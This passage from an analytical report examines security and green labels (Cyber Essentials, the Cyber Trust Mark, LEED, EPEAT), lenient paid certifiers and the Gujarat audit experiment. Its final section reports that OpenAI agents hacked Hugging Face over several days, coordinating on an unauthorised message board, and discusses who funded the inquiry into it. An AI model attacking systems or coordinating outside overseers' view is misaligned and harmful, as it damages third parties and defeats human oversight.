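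Foreign recognition gives makers another reason to seek a higher level. Finland agreed to recognise the Singaporean label in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. The Finnish agreement starts at Level 3 and the German one at Level 2, so a device with only the compulsory level benefits from neither. A maker with a home market of about six million people may gain more from one test that counts in several countries than from any premium local shoppers pay. More governments may follow. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) came out of the initiative's fifth conference, in November.

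### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, sets requirements for an organisation's firewalls, settings, user accounts, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs the answers and a certifier reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also scans the organisation's systems and tests a sample of its devices. Both certificates last 12 months.

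Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same defences as the basic level and adds only proof that they exist. The two levels differ in assurance, like the audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

At the end of February 2024, just over 31,000 organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate, only about 0.6% of the more than 5 million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. An organisation needs the basic certificate before it can get Plus, and well under half go on to do so. Cost is one obstacle for small organisations. The *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* from IASME, which runs the scheme, mentions a programme that brought 311 small and vulnerable organisations to Plus for free. Many others may never have heard of the scheme, since awareness has fallen in recent years, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the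 Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

### Careful firms and the insurance figures

The British government published an official evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), on the scheme's tenth anniversary. One finding in the government's summary, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, is that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other standards. The evaluation relied largely on surveys and interviews with users. Users can report what they changed after certifying, but they are poorly placed to know which attacks would otherwise have succeeded. They may also be reluctant to say that a certificate they paid for was not worth the money.

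Insurance records measure harm more directly. In a speech on the same day, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. She said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits. According to CyberSmart, an earlier version of the comparison found that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy.

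Comparing firms with the same policy removes differences in what the insurer covers, but not differences between the firms. A firm that chooses to certify was probably more careful to begin with. In an invented example, careful firms make 10 claims a year per 1,000 firms and careless ones make 50. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, certified firms would make 63% fewer claims (14 per 1,000 firms, compared with 38) even if the certificate had no effect. For the difference to reach 92%, the certificate would have to cut certified firms' claims by about 78%.

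Certified firms already being careful could explain the whole 92% only under extreme assumptions. If every certified firm were careful, and 30% of the others were too, careless firms would have to claim more than 17 times as often as careful ones. So the certificate probably helps, though less than the minister's figure suggests. Firm size could also distort the comparison, because small firms may attract fewer attacks. Many certifiers also include insurance with the certificate, often free, and a firm that never chose its policy might forget to claim on it.

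A better test would look at firms that had to certify. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires Plus from all the advisers who sell its services, and IASME quotes the company as reporting "around 80% reduction" in security incidents. Careless advisers had to certify along with careful ones, so selection is a much smaller problem. But the figure is the company's own, and without a comparison group it could include the effect of other security measures introduced over the same period.

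### The level that customers require

Since 2014, the British government has required Cyber Essentials certification for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal data or certain IT services. Most of these contracts require only the basic certificate, though a department can ask for Cyber Essentials Plus when the risk is greater. The requirement gives suppliers a reason to get the basic certificate, but no reason to get Plus unless they are preparing for a contract that requires it.

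Most certificate holders stop at the basic level, which is consistent with that incentive but does not prove its effect. Nobody has separated the firms that certified for a contract from those that had other reasons, and some would stop there because Plus costs more. St James's Place shows that a customer can get suppliers to the higher level by specifying it. Clark also said that organisations requiring the certificate from their suppliers had fewer incidents involving those suppliers. American business customers similarly ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, in which auditors assess a supplier's controls.

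The low uptake also suggests that the purchasing requirement has led few firms beyond those it covers to get the certificate. A local builder or a supermarket supplier that does not sell to central government gains nothing from the requirement, and its customers seldom ask for the certificate.

### The Cyber Trust Mark before its first product

The US Cyber Trust Mark was supposed to combine a consumer label with a federal purchasing requirement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio devices, adopted the voluntary framework for wireless household products in March 2024. A qualifying product would carry a pass/fail mark and a QR code linking to details such as how long the maker promised security updates. The label would cover the device and the app and online services it needs, since an attacker can get in through any of them.

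The FCC left most of the work to private bodies. Label administrators would approve products, and a lead administrator would recommend the standards and tests. The FCC chose UL Solutions, the successor to the fire insurers' laboratory of 1894, as lead administrator. UL submitted its recommendations in June 2025, according to Covington's *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator* (2026). That month the FCC paused the programme because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL withdrew on 19 December.

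The FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, an industry group for device security, in April 2026 (FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026)). But the standards and tests are still unsettled. Administrators cannot approve any product until they are accredited for the programme, and they have six months to obtain accreditation once the standards take effect (FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026)). Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, said in 2026 that she hoped products with the mark would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta's *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (2026)). As of December 2026, more than three years after the programme was announced, no product carries the mark.

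The delay is expensive for the certifiers, who can't earn fees from makers until the label exists. The government pays them nothing, and they must share the lead administrator's costs and accept "the risk of loss". One administrator, the certification arm of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had already left in August 2025.

President Trump kept his predecessor's purchasing requirement in an order of June 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The order told officials to take steps to amend federal purchasing rules so that, from 4 January 2027, agencies would require vendors' consumer connected products to carry the mark. That date is a month away, and vendors cannot comply because nobody can grant the mark. Agencies would have to postpone the requirement, waive it or stop buying such products.

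Some US agencies would struggle to check what they own, even with labelled products on sale. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the government's rules for listing their networked devices. Another seven had no inventory at all two years after the deadline.

Makers of household products will have to decide whether the mark is worth having if the federal government isn't guaranteed to buy their products. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC refused to protect participants from lawsuits or override state law. A maker that advertises its security might therefore give customers more grounds to sue after a hack. California's legislators also decided against legal protection for participants when they removed the liability shield from SB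 813.

### What a label means after a software update

When a maker updates a labelled device, the software on it differs from the certified version. A scheme could cancel the certificate after every update, but makers would then delay fixes to keep their labels. If the scheme ignores updates, a maker could add a badly written feature the day after passing.

Higher-level labels are harder to keep accurate as software changes. A Level 1 claim that the maker supplies updates can remain true after many updates, but a Level 4 claim that a laboratory failed to break in applies to one version of the software and may be false of the next. A stricter tier of this kind therefore needs more frequent checks, which adds to its cost.

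| | Singapore's scheme | Cyber Essentials | Cyber Trust Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | A device | An organisation | A device with its app and services |
| How long it lasts | While updates continue, up to three years | 12 months | Three years, as proposed |
| Rule on updates | The maker must supply them | The organisation must install important ones within 14 days | The maker states how long it will supply them |
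| Latest uptake | 870 products (February 2026) | Over 31,000 organisations (February 2024) | None (December 2026) |

Cyber Essentials comes closest to certifying an ongoing practice. It requires an organisation to install updates for serious flaws within 14 days of their release, so these changes to its software don't cast doubt on its certificate. But the organisation could stop installing updates the week after its assessment, and its customers might not find out until the certificate expired.

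A committee of interested parties recommended that the American mark be renewed every five years, to spare makers the expense of more frequent renewals. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that the FCC's staff favour three years because they fear the longer period would leave consumers with "outdated cybersecurity protections". At each renewal, the product would have to meet any requirements added since the last one. If new threats appear at a steady rate, the average time between a threat's appearance and the next renewal is 18 months on a three-year cycle and 30 months on a five-year one. However, a maker with 15 labelled products would have to renew five a year on the three-year cycle, instead of three.

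The FCC is also considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children. This would focus spending on products where a hack could do the most harm, while makers of other products could keep the cheaper, less frequent checks.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange than expiry. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, lists open questions, including what to do when products stop complying and when administrators quit or lose their authority. If UL had left after approving a thousand products, someone else would have had to handle their renewals and complaints. Comments are due by 23 December 2026.

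Unlike a printed mark, an online record can be updated after a product leaves the factory. The American QR code would link to such a record, and Singapore's label carries a registration number that a buyer can look up. Both help a shopper who checks before buying. They are much less help to someone who has owned a camera for four years, who would have to think to check the record again to learn that the updates had stopped.

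## Government purchasing of certified buildings and electronics

Britain's Cyber Essentials rule for government contracts seems to have led few firms outside government supply to get a certificate. Public purchasing had a wider effect in California, where private developers certified more of their buildings after some cities began to require a green certificate for new city buildings. Governments can also drop such rules, as the US did with a federal rule on electronics after almost 18 years.

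### How LEED awards its levels

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a voluntary building rating that the non-profit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A building has to meet some basic requirements and then earns points for its site, energy and water use, materials and indoor air. It needs 40 of 110 possible points to be rated Certified, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum, according to Metropolis' *Will the New Version of LEED Be Better?* Developers choose which points to pursue. Some are cheap to earn, such as those for bicycle racks, while those for cleaning up polluted land can be very expensive.

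LEED certifies a building's design more than the building in use. Outside reviewers check the developer's documents for each credit, but LEED has never required much inspection on site or after people move in.

Certification fees come to a few thousand dollars. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) estimates that extra design work and documentation add about $30,000 for a typical project. Better materials and equipment are a further cost. *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards* (Rysman, Simcoe and Wang) cites one estimate that a Certified building costs 0.7% more than an ordinary one and a Platinum building 6.5% more. Owners may recover some of this, since several studies have found that certified offices earn 3 to 5% more in rent.

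### Californian cities that certified their own buildings

Simcoe and Toffel studied 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. By 2008, some had adopted green-building policies that applied only to municipal buildings and usually required LEED. Private developers in those cities did not have to certify their buildings.

The adopting cities averaged about 144,000 people, compared with 25,000 in the others, and their voters were more likely to support environmental ballot measures. To account for these differences, the researchers sorted cities into bands by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of local environmental preferences. They compared each adopting city only with cities in the same two bands, and weighted the comparison cities so that both groups had the same mix of bands. If a combination of bands contained two adopters and ten other cities,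 for example, each of the ten counted as a fifth of a city. This left 26 adopters and 180 comparison cities. The two groups then also had similar incomes, education and voting records, which the researchers had not used for matching.

Simcoe and Toffel also looked at 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one, and matched them with 291 others. The table shows the extra registrations and professionals for each year a policy had been in force. The percentages are relative to the average total per city over the whole period.

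| | Cities with a policy | Bordering cities |
|---|---|---|
| Government buildings registered for LEED | 0.56 (60%) | 0.06 (23%) |
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (29%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| LEED Accredited Professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

For every additional building that an adopting city's government registered, private developers there registered almost four more. The estimate for accredited professionals (architects, engineers, contractors and others who have passed an exam on the standard) in adopting cities is less certain than the other figures.

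### Whether greener towns would have moved anyway

A city council that votes for green buildings may govern a place where developers would have built them anyway. Matching similar cities reduces this problem but can't remove it, because two cities with the same number of Priuses may still differ in ways nobody measured.

The councils of the bordering cities had not adopted a policy, so neither a council's enthusiasm nor favourable treatment from its planning office can explain why developers there registered more buildings. But these cities may share a regional trend with the neighbours that did adopt one. Professionals in the bordering cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those in the comparison cities before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about a coming policy may have prompted them to seek it. Private registrations showed no such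 difference beforehand.

The researchers also compared each city with itself before and after the policy, which removes any constant differences between cities. Registrations still rose in the bordering cities. In the adopting cities the estimated rise was large, but so uncertain that the policy may have had no effect there. Public purchasing therefore probably increased private certification, but the estimate of 2.1 buildings a year could be much too high or too low.

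### Why private developers followed

A developer who wants a certified building needs architects and contractors who know the standard, but they have little reason to learn it until developers ask for it, so each side can keep waiting for the other. A city that has to certify its own buildings ends the wait by guaranteeing some work. Professionals study for the exam, which cost about $350 in 2004, and suppliers may begin to stock suitable materials. Private developers can then hire people who already know the standard.

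Simcoe and Toffel found no sign that falling costs drove the result, although costs might be expected to fall as suppliers gain experience and face more competition. Lower prices should have made the most difference in small cities, where few specialists compete, but the effect was no larger there. Nor was it larger in greener cities, where one would expect a larger effect if the policies had worked mainly by making people aware of LEED. These tests are indirect because the researchers had no data on prices.

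The study tested more directly whether policies increase private registrations by adding specialists, using cities without a policy of their own. A policy 25 to 50 miles away is unlikely to influence a developer directly, but it can add to the specialists working in the area between, because half of all building sites are within 28 miles of their architect's or contractor's office. Private registrations were higher where distant policies had raised the number of nearby professionals. Each private registration also led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. A regional fashion for green building could still account for part of the first result, but the study found both of the effects that must exist if a shortage of specialists was holding developers back.

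### Scores just above the threshold

Certification also changed how developers designed their buildings. Earlier versions of LEED awarded up to 69 points, and Gold began at 39. In *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) examined 5,238 new buildings and found 48 with 38 points and 523 with 39. At the Silver threshold, the number jumped from 66 to 494. Energy bills don't change abruptly at 39 points, so the obvious explanation is that developers valued the Gold label itself.

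Matisoff and colleagues estimated how many buildings would have earned each score without thresholds, and concluded that almost 19% scored higher than they otherwise would have. That reading is optimistic, because they also found fewer buildings than they estimated at every score from 41 to 51. Some owners may have stopped at 39 when they would otherwise have gone further. The method is too rough to show how many buildings moved in each direction.

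The pattern persisted in a later analysis of 30,000 projects, published in the trade magazine Building Enclosure, which found that the most common score among Gold buildings was the minimum for Gold. A city that requires Silver for its own buildings, as Santa Cruz did from 2005, should expect many of them to go no further than Silver.

More levels give owners more thresholds to aim for. Rysman and colleagues found that developers tended to choose a different LEED level from that of certified buildings nearby, to stand out. In their simulation, cutting LEED from four levels to two would lead some owners to do more but would reduce investment overall. With only two levels, the best dividing line would be between Silver and Gold. Platinum is too hard to reach to influence many projects, and a threshold below Gold would let owners who now aim for Gold do less.

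### Predicted and measured energy use

According to the sustainability news site Trellis, LEED buildings were designed to be about 27% more energy-efficient on average than they would have had to be without LEED. The measured savings in US federal buildings were much smaller.

In 2010 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, announced a $5.55 billion plan to save energy in its buildings. It chose to certify them under LEED or a similar scheme, Green Globes. *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?* (Clay, Severnini and Sun, 2021) compared changes in energy use at 60 federal buildings that earned LEED certificates after renovation with changes at similar federal buildings without certificates. Certification reduced energy use by an estimated 3%, but the true effect could be anything from a 12% reduction to a 6% increase.

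Clay and colleagues give three likely reasons. Managers with limited budgets could earn points for things other than energy, such as saving water. Energy use may have risen gradually after the period that counted towards the certificate. The uncertified buildings were also improving, so the 3% measures only what LEED added to a general trend. The 27% compares designs with a requirement, so the gap between the two figures is not entirely due to buildings performing worse than promised.

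Buildings whose energy score was one standard deviation higher used about 13% less energy after certification. A government that mainly wants lower energy use should therefore specify a minimum energy score as well as an overall level. Choosing a label that covers only energy might not have reduced energy use. Clay and colleagues cite research that found no savings from Energy Star certificates for commercial buildings, because the buildings that earned them were already efficient.

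LEED's fifth version, launched in 2025, partly addresses this. Platinum buildings must now be highly energy-efficient and run entirely on renewable electricity, however many points they earn elsewhere. The American Institute of Architects' *What you should know about LEED version 5* adds that all projects must register on a platform that compares their predicted and actual performance. Maryland has drafted rules that would make several optional LEED credits compulsory for state-funded buildings.

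### EPEAT and the federal purchasing rule

EPEAT is a label for computers, phones, televisions and other electronics. It dates from 2006 and is owned by the Global Electronics Council, a non-profit organisation. Every registered product must meet a set of criteria on matters such as hazardous chemicals, energy use and recycling. Meeting these criteria earns a Bronze rating. Silver also requires at least 50% of the optional points, and Gold at least 75%, according to EPEAT.

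In the original design, makers declared which criteria a product met, and EPEAT checked a sample of these declarations after registration. This let makers register new models quickly, which matters for products that may be on sale for only a year or two. Unlike the self-certification of motorcycle helmets, EPEAT included regular checks by the label's owner, who could remove a product from the register. Some recent rounds have included laboratory tests of computers, displays and phones.

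In January 2007, soon after EPEAT began, an executive order required federal agencies to meet at least 95% of their electronics needs with EPEAT-registered products, wherever EPEAT had a standard for that type of product. The requirement entered the federal purchasing rules that December. The Federal Register notice *Federal Acquisition Regulation; EPEAT Items* records an objection to making a private body the source of government standards. The objector wanted agencies to accept any independent certificate showing that a product met the technical standards behind EPEAT.

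Buyers worldwide have reported buying 2.4 billion EPEAT products since 2006, according to the Global Electronics Council. That total does not separate Bronze products from Gold or show how many purchases the federal rule caused. The standard federal contract clause accepted Bronze, though officials could ask for Silver or better. The rule therefore gave manufacturers a strong reason to register their products but much less reason to improve their grade.

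In the summer of 2012, Apple withdrew its 39 registered products from EPEAT. It had just launched a thin laptop with a glued-in battery, and EPEAT's criteria favoured products that are easy to take apart. Officials in San Francisco said that city departments would stop buying Apple computers. Within days Apple called the withdrawal a mistake and returned. It mentioned complaints from loyal customers, so lost government sales may not have been its main concern. That October, EPEAT decided that the thin laptops met its standard, which critics of the design disputed. EPEAT kept a major manufacturer, but it may have done so by interpreting its criteria generously.

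### The end of the federal requirement

The EPEAT requirement rested on executive orders and purchasing rules, and Congress had never made it law. In 2024 the government replaced the contract clauses that named EPEAT with a general duty to buy sustainable products. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), agencies still had to buy EPEAT-registered electronics, but only because EPEAT was among the labels the EPA recommended.

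In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the 2024 rule. A wider rewrite of the purchasing rules then limited "sustainable products" to those covered by programmes Congress has written into law. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Moves Forward with Rollback of Sustainable Procurement Language in FAR*, this kept Energy Star but dropped the EPA's recommended labels, including EPEAT. The law firm warns that makers who invested in greener products may now compete for federal contracts with makers who did not.

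*FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 23* (Koses, 2025) applied the new text to the GSA's purchases from 3 November 2025. Agencies may still choose EPEAT products. The new text is formally a temporary departure from the old rules, and the government plans 12 rules to make the whole rewrite permanent (*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026). The first four, proposed in June 2026, did not include the part on sustainable purchasing, according to a list from the SBA Office of Advocacy.

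### A label without its largest buyer

EPEAT is still operating and is moving to stricter criteria, EPEAT 2.0, which every product on the register must meet by July 2027. Dell and HP had products ready when the new version launched. California still buys registered electronics, and Ireland's public purchasing office has welcomed the new criteria.

The Global Electronics Council credited the winners of its 2025 awards for purchasers with avoiding 1.2 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. *Institutions Cut 224,000 Metric Tons of CO₂ Through EPEAT Registered Procurement* (2026) reports a figure 81% lower for the 2026 winners. This fall is poor evidence of a federal effect, because the totals depend on which organisations won and how the council calculated their savings.

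A label might survive such a loss for a while and then fail suddenly because of the makers' costs. In an invented example, a maker sells 1 million laptops a year, and meeting the standard adds $2 to the cost of each. Buyers who insist on the label take 300,000 of them, at a profit of $30 each before the extra cost. The maker could save $1.4 million by leaving the better parts out of the other 700,000, but designing and stocking a second version would cost $2 million a year. It therefore builds every laptop to the standard, and the 700,000 customers who didn't ask for a greener product also get one.

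Suppose the federal government leaves and only 100,000 sales still depend on the label. Those sales bring in $3 million, more than the $2 million cost of meeting the standard on every laptop, so the maker keeps meeting it. But if those sales fall below about 67,000, the maker will drop the standard for everyone. The remaining buyers therefore have more influence than their market share suggests, as long as there are enough of them. Because electronics makers plan models well ahead, any effect of the 2025 change on designs may not be visible yet.

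### Conditions for moving a market

A public buyer has to be large enough for suppliers to respond to its demands. American governments pay for about 26% of maintenance and repair construction. Government's share is this high in few other industries, and Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same effect where it buys less. The Californian cities also acted while LEED was still becoming the dominant standard, so their demand could decide whether local firms learned it. Another purchasing rule would add little where every architect already knows the standard.

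Private customers also benefit only if they share something with the public buyer, which is the production line for laptops and local specialists for buildings. Similarly, research found that government purchases of cars that can run on ethanol led more filling stations to supply it. Cyber Essentials has no obvious equivalent, since a government supplier that secures its own computers does little to make security cheaper for other firms.

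Officials also need a standard that they can check and that measures what they want. A contracting officer can look up a laptop on EPEAT's register in minutes and verify a LEED plaque just as easily. But the GSA wanted energy savings, and buildings could earn the certificate it required partly in other ways, so the requirement saved little energy.

Finally, suppliers must expect the requirement to last, because an architect who studies for an exam or a manufacturer that redesigns a laptop recoups the investment over several years. Energy Star kept its place in federal purchasing because Congress had put it in a statute, while a new president could remove EPEAT within months. But a law that names one private label may tie the government to it even after a better one appears or the label's owner relaxes the criteria to keep a large manufacturer from leaving. A statute could reduce that risk,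 as the objector to the EPEAT rule had suggested, by requiring products to meet a published technical standard and letting any competent certifier confirm that they do.

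## Certifiers paid by the firms they certify

A law that accepts a certificate from any competent certifier lets each maker choose the most lenient one. Most voluntary marks have the same weakness, because the maker usually hires and pays the certifier. Even a good standard then helps buyers little, because a product that falls short of it may still carry the mark. Researchers have measured this problem in website privacy seals, credit ratings and Indian factory audits, and they also tested a remedy for the audits.

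### Websites with a privacy seal

In the late 1990s, a group of reputable companies that wanted to avoid federal rules on online privacy founded TRUSTe, which let websites display its seal. At first a site needed only a privacy policy to qualify. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal identified safer sites, using SiteAdvisor's safety data on about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's automated software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman ran the same test for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

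| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less if it displayed the seal.

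Sites with many features can fail automated tests in more ways, and they may be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a member could send or what software it could offer. A test address entered in one member's sign-up form received 485 emails a week, and that member's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that visitors take the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His figures therefore show that the seal was of little use to visitors, but they do not measure how many members broke TRUSTe's rules.

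Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A site that plans to install spyware gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, and it can get one if the check is easy. TRUSTe relied mainly on members' own assessments and on complaints from users. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, while rejected applicants paid no fee. Esther Dyson, one of TRUSTe's founders, said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

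TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures suggest that TRUSTe did some real checking before certifying applicants, but they don't cover what members did afterwards.

TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (This share is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, not just the most visited sites.) Edelman applied recent safety ratings to old membership lists, so the trend reflects who joined, not changes in members' behaviour. He suggests that users learn slowly, which lets later, less trustworthy members profit from the reputation of the early ones.

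BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely but approved them slowly, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed its privacy programme to new applicants. Its better result is based on three bad sites and could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that stricter checks worked. BBBOnLine's experience does suggest that a careful certifier can struggle to compete with a lenient one.

In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which had told the public that it reviewed every member each year, had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped, which may well have been cheaper than doing the reviews.

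### Shopping for the kindest credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and S&P dominated the business for decades, and legislators and regulators often called for more competition. Competition can lead certifiers to full disclosure in Lizzeri's model, where they always follow the disclosure rule they have announced. Real certifiers may bend their rules to win a client.

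Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. The ratings rose, matched market interest rates less closely, and predicted defaults less well. If borrowers had become safer, that would explain the higher ratings, but there would be no obvious reason for the predictions to get worse. The results therefore suggest that the agencies became more lenient, although other changes in the debt market over the same years could have contributed.

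Rating shopping, in which a borrower looks for the agency that will give the highest grade, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors, and each is equally likely to rate a bond one grade too low, correctly, or one grade too high. A borrower who uses a single agency gets the right grade on average. A borrower who sees all three ratings and publishes only the best is rated two-thirds of a grade too high on average, because at least one agency errs upwards in 19 cases out of 27.

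Agencies can also respond by relaxing their criteria. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes an insider's complaint that parts of the market penalise quality. Borrowers chose the agency that would grant the highest rating for the smallest safety margin. The passage adds that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since investors don't want downgrades of bonds they already own. Having investors pay for ratings would therefore not remove every reason to inflate them.

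Some evidence suggests that the fee is part of the problem. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would charge for their ratings up front. An agency paid in advance has less reason to inflate a borrower's rating. But the borrower can still choose another agency next time, so the agreement left much of the incentive in place.

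### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports.

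Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A business customer could likewise check whether the fee for a supplier's security report, such as a SOC 2 report, would cover the auditor's time. If it would not, the report may be a template with the supplier's name added.

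Duflo and her colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for that half. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

| | Usual arrangement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
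| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineers from independent colleges made the repeat measurements, or back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

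The researchers also back-checked some of the plants that hired their own auditors, to find out how accurate ordinary audits were. Those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit for soot and dust, with most readings just below it. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants were above the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on better auditors joining the scheme. These firms became more honest when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant and someone might check their work.

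The plants in the experiment also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. For one common measure of organic pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged waste water without further treatment. Such plants averaged 191, and the legal limit was 30, which helps to explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very high readings at the other plants raised the estimated fall, which is only 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap them.

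This is the best evidence that changing how certifiers work can repair a corrupted scheme. Plants were assigned at random, so cleaner or more honest ones were no more likely to end up in the experiment. That kind of selection weakened the figures for Cyber Essentials and green buildings. The back-checks gave an independent measure of the truth, and the researchers measured the effect on pollution itself as well as on the audit reports. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

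The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the experiment at once. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might collude with the auditors.

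The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. In a voluntary scheme, a maker assigned a strict auditor can give up the mark.

### An AI inquiry that ran on the company's credits

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents coordinated the attack, which lasted several days, on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

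The investigators used AI for much of the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free, and that the model they used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. The investigators warned that relying on these credits could weaken their inquiry, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

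Free credits are less of a temptation than a fee, because investigators can't keep them as income. But a company that supplies them can decide how large an inquiry will be and whether there will be another. If the investigators use a model related to the one under investigation, it may overlook the same things that model does. A rival company's model would reduce that risk, though the rival might benefit from a damaging report.

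METR's report does not look like a favour to OpenAI. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's own report on the incident lacking in self-reflection and METR's far more alarming. But this is one case, and it became public because OpenAI let outsiders in, so we can't infer from it how many other incidents companies have kept to themselves.

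### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

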